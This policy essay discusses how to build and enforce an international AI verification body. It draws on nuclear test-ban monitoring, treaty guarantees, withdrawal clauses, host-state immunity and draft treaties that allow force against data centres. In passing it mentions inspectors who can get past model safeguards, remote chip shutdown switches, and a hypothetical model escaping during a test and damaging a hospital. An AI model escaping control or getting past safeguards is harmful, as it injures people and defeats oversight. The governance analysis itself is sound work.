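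An AI version could begin with one data centre in each country. The operators would record the size of a training run in a sealed envelope. American, Chinese and neutral teams would then estimate the size with their own equipment, open the envelope and publish all the results. Some trials should involve undeclared runs, or the experiment would repeat the weakness of CORRTEX. Experts from both countries already work together on the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify.

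### A network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999, still needs nine more ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Its signatories didn't wait for that to happen before they set up a preparatory organisation and funded it to build the monitoring system.

The plan calls for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, while others collect radioactive particles and gases. By 30 June 2025 the organisation had installed 301 stations and certified 292 (CTBTO, 2025). The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared. Within hours of a suspected explosion, every country that signed the treaty receives the time, place and strength of the event, and can study the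 raw data itself.

The organisation cannot carry out a real on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, so it holds practice exercises. It ran one in Hungary in 2024 and chose Namibia for a full-scale one in 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The stations also help countries issue tsunami warnings, which gives governments with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to keep paying.

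The network has made a sizeable test much harder to hide, but it has not ended suspicion among the great powers. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, and both denied it. European Interest's *Nuclear weapons monitor warns over risk of escalation* reports that Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, defended its ability to detect explosions. A government that distrusts its rival can still question whether very small explosions would be detected, as the treaty's American opponents did in 1999.

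Governments could set up a preparatory organisation for AI, like the one for the nuclear test-ban treaty. It could develop equipment, train inspectors and practise at volunteer sites while governments were still negotiating the main treaty. However, the test-ban monitoring network still lacks some stations after almost 30 years, and AI inspectors would need to be ready much sooner.

### How far AI could move in two years

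METR, an American research group, measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If a neutral body took two years to set up and the rate held, there would be

24 ÷ 4 = 6 doublings, and 2^6 = 64

By the time the body opened, AI systems could complete tasks 64 times as long as when governments approved the plan. If they could handle 16-hour tasks at approval, they could handle 1,024-hour tasks by the opening, or about six months of full-time work.

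The rate is uncertain, and small differences in it have large effects over two years. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Britain's institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months on a stricter measure, which requires the system to succeed 80 percent of the time.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
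|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 times | 17 times | About 290 times |
| 4 months | 3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3 times | 11 times |

METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that level. A system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is also not 64 times as dangerous. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a test would be badly out of date two years after it was designed.

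As with compute thresholds, the charter should specify who may change the tests and how often, but not the tests themselves. The body could review its tests every three or four months, keep some of the questions secret and retire any test that most new models pass. It should spend part of its budget on tests for systems that do not exist yet.

The founders could also start work before they have permanent staff. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggested continuing an existing British-led scientific report during the time it takes to hire staff and settle procedures for a new process. An interim AI team could borrow perhaps 30 people from national institutes and begin with incident reports and shared tests. It could also help run the US-China incident channel, which the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA would probably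 need dedicated technical staff.

Borrowed staff damaged UNSCOM in Iraq, so the interim team would need strict limits. Its members should come from rival countries and report only to the new body. They should leave within 18 months unless they win a permanent post in open competition. The Institute for Progress regards staff loans as a piecemeal solution even for the American institute, and an international body would also face divided loyalties. If half the staff were still on loan after three years, outsiders could reasonably doubt the body's independence.

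### Could a strong inspectorate look like a threat?

People who can get past a model's safeguards or find weaknesses in software could use the same skills to attack. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, and Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving that kind of help. A government might reasonably fear a body that had excellent hackers and detailed information about data centres, and whose members included that government's rivals.

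The founders can reduce this fear by limiting what the body keeps and does while still hiring very good people. It should promptly report software weaknesses to whoever can fix them, not stockpile them, and have no authority to enter a computer system without the owner's knowledge. The test-ban organisation sends the same data to every country that signed the treaty, and an AI body could likewise send its findings to the American and Chinese governments at the same moment. Giving the body any new power should require both governments' consent.

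A weak inspectorate can be threatening too, because it may accuse governments of violations they didn't commit. In the 1980s, American analysts overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests because they corrected wrongly for the rock at the test site, and their government spent years accusing the Soviet Union of violations that probably never happened. A similar mistake about a Chinese or American training run could persuade the other side to abandon its own limits. More skilled inspectors would make fewer such mistakes. They would still threaten a government that was secretly breaking the agreement, but an inspectorate that didn't would be of no use to the other governments.

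## Writing the guarantee and planning for a breach

In a guarantee, governments promise to respond to a violation in a particular way. A guarantee for an AI body could cover an attack on the body, such as a host state seizing its computers, or a member's breach of the rules, such as a secret training run.

A guarantor can promise any of four things:

- To respect: it will leave the body alone and keep the rules itself.
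- To consult: it will meet the other guarantors if someone reports a breach.
- To assist: it will help the victim, for example by replacing lost funds or moving the body's staff and data to another country.
- To punish: it will impose a cost on the violator, such as ending chip exports.

Governments give the first two promises fairly easily, and the signatories of the 1962 agreement on Laos made only those two. Promises to assist or punish are harder to obtain because they may commit a government to a damaging dispute years later.

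### Luxembourg and the collective guarantee

In 1867 Luxembourg belonged to the Dutch king, but Prussian troops held its fortress because the country had been part of the German Confederation, which broke up the year before. Napoleon III of France tried to buy Luxembourg, Prussia objected, and France demanded that the Prussian troops leave. To avoid a war, the powers met in London and signed a treaty on 11 May that made Luxembourg permanently neutral under their "collective guarantee". Prussia withdrew its troops, and Luxembourg had to demolish the fortress and keep only enough soldiers for public order.

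Otto von Bismarck, who led the Prussian government, wanted more than a moral engagement from the other powers. Lord Loftus, the British ambassador in Berlin, had proposed a weaker guarantee, under which each power would promise not to attack Luxembourg but would have almost no duty to defend it, according to a speech of 14 June in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates.

British ministers then told Parliament that they had promised little. The foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, compared the guarantee to limited liability. Britain would act if the other guarantors did, but it did not have to act alone. A week later, Hansard records, Lord Houghton complained that Stanley and his father, the prime minister Lord Derby, had contradicted each other. The Spectator's *News of the Week* remarked that they seemed to want credit both for preventing a war and for taking on no new obligation.

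The British reading made the guarantee useless against the powers most likely to break it. Prussia was a guarantor, so if it invaded, the guarantors could not all act together, and none of the others would have a duty to act.

The treaty still helped for a time. It ended the crisis of 1867, and Luxembourg stayed out of the war between France and Prussia three years later. In December 1870 Bismarck accused Luxembourg of breaking its neutrality and threatened to stop respecting it. According to Project Runeberg's *Arbitration*, the Austrian chancellor, Count Beust, replied that it was up to the powers that had signed the treaty to look into the charge. Prussia did not carry out its threat.

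Germany, which had inherited Prussia's guarantee, invaded Luxembourg on 2 August 1914 with about 5,000 soldiers. Luxembourg had about 400. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, asked for a review of Britain's obligations. According to the Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*, the review concluded that no signatory had to defend Luxembourg unless all of them did. Britain went to war on 4 August over Belgium, whose guarantee Derby had described in 1867 as binding each power separately. Germany occupied Luxembourg until the war ended.

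The Locarno treaty of 1925, which covered Germany's western borders, avoided this problem. Its parties guaranteed the borders "collectively and severally" (quoted in *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence*), so each had a duty of its own. But when Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, the League of Nations declared a breach and no guarantor used force. The better wording had removed an excuse for inaction without making the guarantors willing to fight.

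### Ukraine's assurances and the talks of 2022

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. It agreed to give them up, and on 5 December 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council for help if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

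The English text calls these promises "assurances". American negotiators avoided the word "guarantees" because it could suggest a duty to defend Ukraine, like the one the United States owes its NATO allies. The Russian and Ukrainian texts use a word that usually means "guarantees". An AI charter in several languages would need to define such terms. Otherwise, each government could tell its public something different.

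When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine called for the consultations. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris, but Russia stayed away. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, although the memorandum did not require either.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine wanted a stronger text, and President Volodymyr Zelensky offered neutrality in return for firm written guarantees. Russian negotiators spoke of an Austrian or Swedish model, but Allison points out that neither country's neutrality came with guarantees. In Istanbul at the end of March, Ukraine proposed that a group of guarantors, including Russia, the United States, Britain, France and China, consult for at most three days after an attack. They would then have to help, if necessary with weapons, armed force or a no-fly zone.

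Russia wanted Ukraine's guarantors to act only if all of them agreed, according to drafts from April 2022 that later became public. Russia would have been one of the guarantors, so it could have attacked Ukraine again and then blocked the response. Ukraine rejected this. Western governments had not agreed to Ukraine's version, which might have obliged them to fight Russia. The dispute over guarantees was not the only reason the talks stalled that spring, because the two sides also disagreed about territory and the size of Ukraine's army.

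### Who decides, and what follows

An AI body's guarantee should therefore bind each guarantor separately, at least for measures a government can carry out alone. Each could promise to stop selling chips to a violator or to keep funding the body if another member left. Governments could still act together, but none would have to wait for the slowest member or the violator.

The charter must also specify who decides whether a breach has occurred. Khrushchev's offer to protect Austria showed the danger of leaving this to a single guarantor. But if all the guarantors must agree, one that is accused of a breach can block the finding. A better arrangement would have the body's technical staff publish the facts, a standing panel of experts and judges decide within a fixed time whether they amount to a breach, and governments choose any serious penalty.

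Excluding the accused from the vote is sensible in a large organisation. In 1992 the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe suspended Yugoslavia without its consent, under a rule called "consensus minus one". But on a council of only the United States and China, that rule would leave the accuser as the sole judge, so an AI council would need other members. If it had seven members, both the accuser and the accused could stand aside, and four of the remaining five could confirm a breach. The United States and China might refuse to give five smaller countries that power, but they would be more likely to accept it if the vote could not authorise force.

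Automatic penalties are more credible because they don't depend on governments being willing to vote for them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts a panel's ruling unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the United States blocked new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working in December 2019. A government that loses can now stall the ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the case. An AI charter should let existing panel members stay until their replacements take office.

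Automatic penalties are also risky, since a mistaken finding would trigger them and leave little room for a settlement. The safest penalties to make automatic are easy to reverse, such as suspending a violator's votes, access to shared services and purchases of new chips. Larger penalties could require a vote.

Some evidence supports trade penalties. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. They also describe a proposal to certify countries that meet AI safety standards and require those countries to restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't.

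### The case for and against the UN

Placing the body inside the United Nations would have advantages. Almost every country already belongs to the UN, so smaller states might see the body as legitimate. It has staff rules, legal immunities and a scale for sharing costs. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member state.

The disadvantage is that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the Security Council's decisions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for a resolution against the invasion, and Russia vetoed it. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China, the two countries most in need of checking, could each veto action against themselves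 or an ally. Amending the Charter to remove the veto would require the consent of all five.

Drafters can sometimes write an agreement so that a veto allows enforcement instead of blocking it. Under the 2015 Iran agreement, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The sanctions returned in September 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

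A separate treaty organisation linked to the UN, like the IAEA and the OPCW, seems the better choice. The AI body could report to the Security Council, but its inspections and automatic penalties would not need the Council's approval. A veto could then block UN sanctions without stopping the rest of the body's work.

### Leaving the agreement

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave with 90 days' notice. In that time, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could finish three runs of 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months' notice, which would allow 12 such runs if inspections stopped on the first day. A longer notice period helps only if the limits and inspections stay in force until it ends.

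Under their draft, a departing country would also have to destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or send them to a place the council had approved. At the price they use, the chips in the American clusters that Epoch AI had counted by October 2025 would be worth about $34 billion. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would be very unlikely to give them up. The clause may still be worth having, because a refusal would warn the other countries early.

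Scher and colleagues list three stronger options that they left out of their draft:

- The United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut down the other's chips.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- The most important computers could stand in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if their owner left.

All three would give countries more reason to stay, but they would also let one country do great damage to another's economy in an unrelated crisis. Hackers might find a way to use the switches. Licences for new chips seem the least dangerous option, provided the chips slowed down before they stopped and hospitals had a reserve.

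Model weights are harder to recover than chips because a departing member can keep a hidden copy. A joint builder could keep the weights itself and let members use the models only through its own computers, so a member that left would lose access. An inspectorate should delete or return a departing country's models and logs by a fixed date, except for any evidence needed for a pending case.

### Immunity under a host agreement

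The body would need a treaty with its host state before it moved in. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities is a good starting point. It bars the authorities from entering UN premises without permission, protects UN property from search and seizure, and protects UN archives wherever they are. Staff have immunity for their official acts, and the secretary-general can waive it.

An AI body would have to update these terms. Its agreement should say that "archives" include model weights, test results and encryption keys, even when stored on rented computers. The host should also promise not to cut off the body's electricity or network connections, or order local companies to hand over its data. Any other country that held the body's computers or backups would need to accept the same terms.

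The host also has to protect the body from others. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby, and expelled them. A host agreement offers less protection against governments that can act from abroad. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The AI body would therefore need every member, not only the host, to promise to exempt its staff and suppliers from sanctions.

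Too much immunity can leave victims without compensation. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died. American courts upheld the UN's immunity when victims sued. If a model escaped during a test and damaged a hospital, the AI body could face a similar claim. Its charter should provide for insurance and an independent tribunal for such cases, so that its immunity does not turn the public against it.

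### How two draft treaties would enforce their rules

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council may then order a challenge inspection, and the country has 24 hours to open the site. Even this fast procedure could take six days, long enough for a hidden site with 10,000 chips to perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the draft's limit.

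If the council finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, governments should use them only after trying measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must explain its purpose publicly, may not annex territory and must stop once the danger is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

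The draft makes it easier for the United States or China to act alone than for the two to judge a dispute together. They would be the council's first members and would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. But a single government could take protective action on "credible evidence" without asking the council first. The council would review the action afterwards, and the attacker could block any criticism if it had a seat.

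An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It treats the accused differently. Its council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, each with one vote and no veto. A majority could order an inspection or find a breach. This is much fairer to other countries, but the United States and China would find it harder to accept.

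The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no comparable list of penalties. Governments bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing it, including any pause triggered by the safety institutes' tests. That may be enough when a company disobeys its own government, but the proposal does not say what happens if a government itself breaks the treaty.

### Can anyone threaten force over AI?

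Critics can object that a threat to bomb data centres would be either unconvincing or dangerous. China and the United States would probably not believe that a group of middle powers would attack them over a training run. A government that did believe the threat might hide its computers underground, put them near civilians or strike first.

False alarms would add to the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors check 1,000 sites and ten of them hide a forbidden run. If they catch nine of the ten but wrongly suspect 2 percent of the innocent sites, they raise about 29 alarms, of which only nine are real. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit an innocent site.

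Scher and colleagues acknowledge that protective actions are harmful and could escalate, but argue that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and abuse less likely. This argument is reasonable for a small country outside the agreement, where an attack is possible and rules might restrain it, but much less convincing between nuclear powers. A neutral body in particular should not recommend or authorise force, because the threatened side would stop admitting the body's inspectors.

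### A breach in numbers

The inequality in the first section can show how much a guarantee might achieve against a leading power that considers a secret training run. As before, G is the gain, S the value of the lost services and P the penalty, while C is now the cost of hiding the run. The power loses the services only if inspectors detect the run, which happens with probability d. The guarantors then impose the penalty with probability r. The power keeps the rules while

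G < C + d × (S + r × P)

All the values below are illustrative. C is 2, S is 4 and P is 20 throughout.

| Situation | G | d | r | Right-hand side | Power's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantors may choose to punish | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10.4 | Keep the rules, just |
| The accused can usually block them | 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.6 | Break the rules |
| Penalties are nearly automatic | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 15.2 | Keep the rules |
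| The same, but the gain looks decisive | 100 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 15.2 | Break the rules |
| Detection and punishment are certain | 100 | 1 | 1 | 26 | Break the rules |

When the gain from cheating is moderate, the wording of the guarantee determines whether cheating is worthwhile. It is worthwhile if the accused has a veto, and clearly unattractive if penalties are automatic.

Better wording is not enough when the gain is decisive. At the detection and response rates in the fourth row, the penalty would have to exceed 177 to deter a breach, almost nine times its original size. A penalty that large would probably hurt the guarantors too, so they would be less likely to impose it. A power that had gained a decisive lead might also be too strong to punish.

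The government's beliefs matter as much as the facts. Suppose it thinks the run might produce a lead worth 100 and will otherwise gain it nothing. The automatic penalties deter it if it puts the chance of success at 10 percent, for an expected gain of 10, but not if it puts the chance at 20 percent, for an expected gain of 20. A confident briefing from its own scientists could therefore undo the guarantee by raising its estimate.

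Stopping the run before it finishes would help more than a larger penalty. If inspectors found nine runs in ten early enough for other governments to prevent the gain, the expected gain from a decisive run would fall from 100 to 10. With r still at 0.9, the right-hand side would be 21.8, and the power would do better by keeping the rules.

But finding a training run does not stop it, and the guarantors might have no safe way to force a nuclear power to switch off its computers. They could instead release the other members from their own training limits as soon as the panel confirmed the breach. The violator would expect those members to exceed the limits too, which would shrink its lead. This would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.
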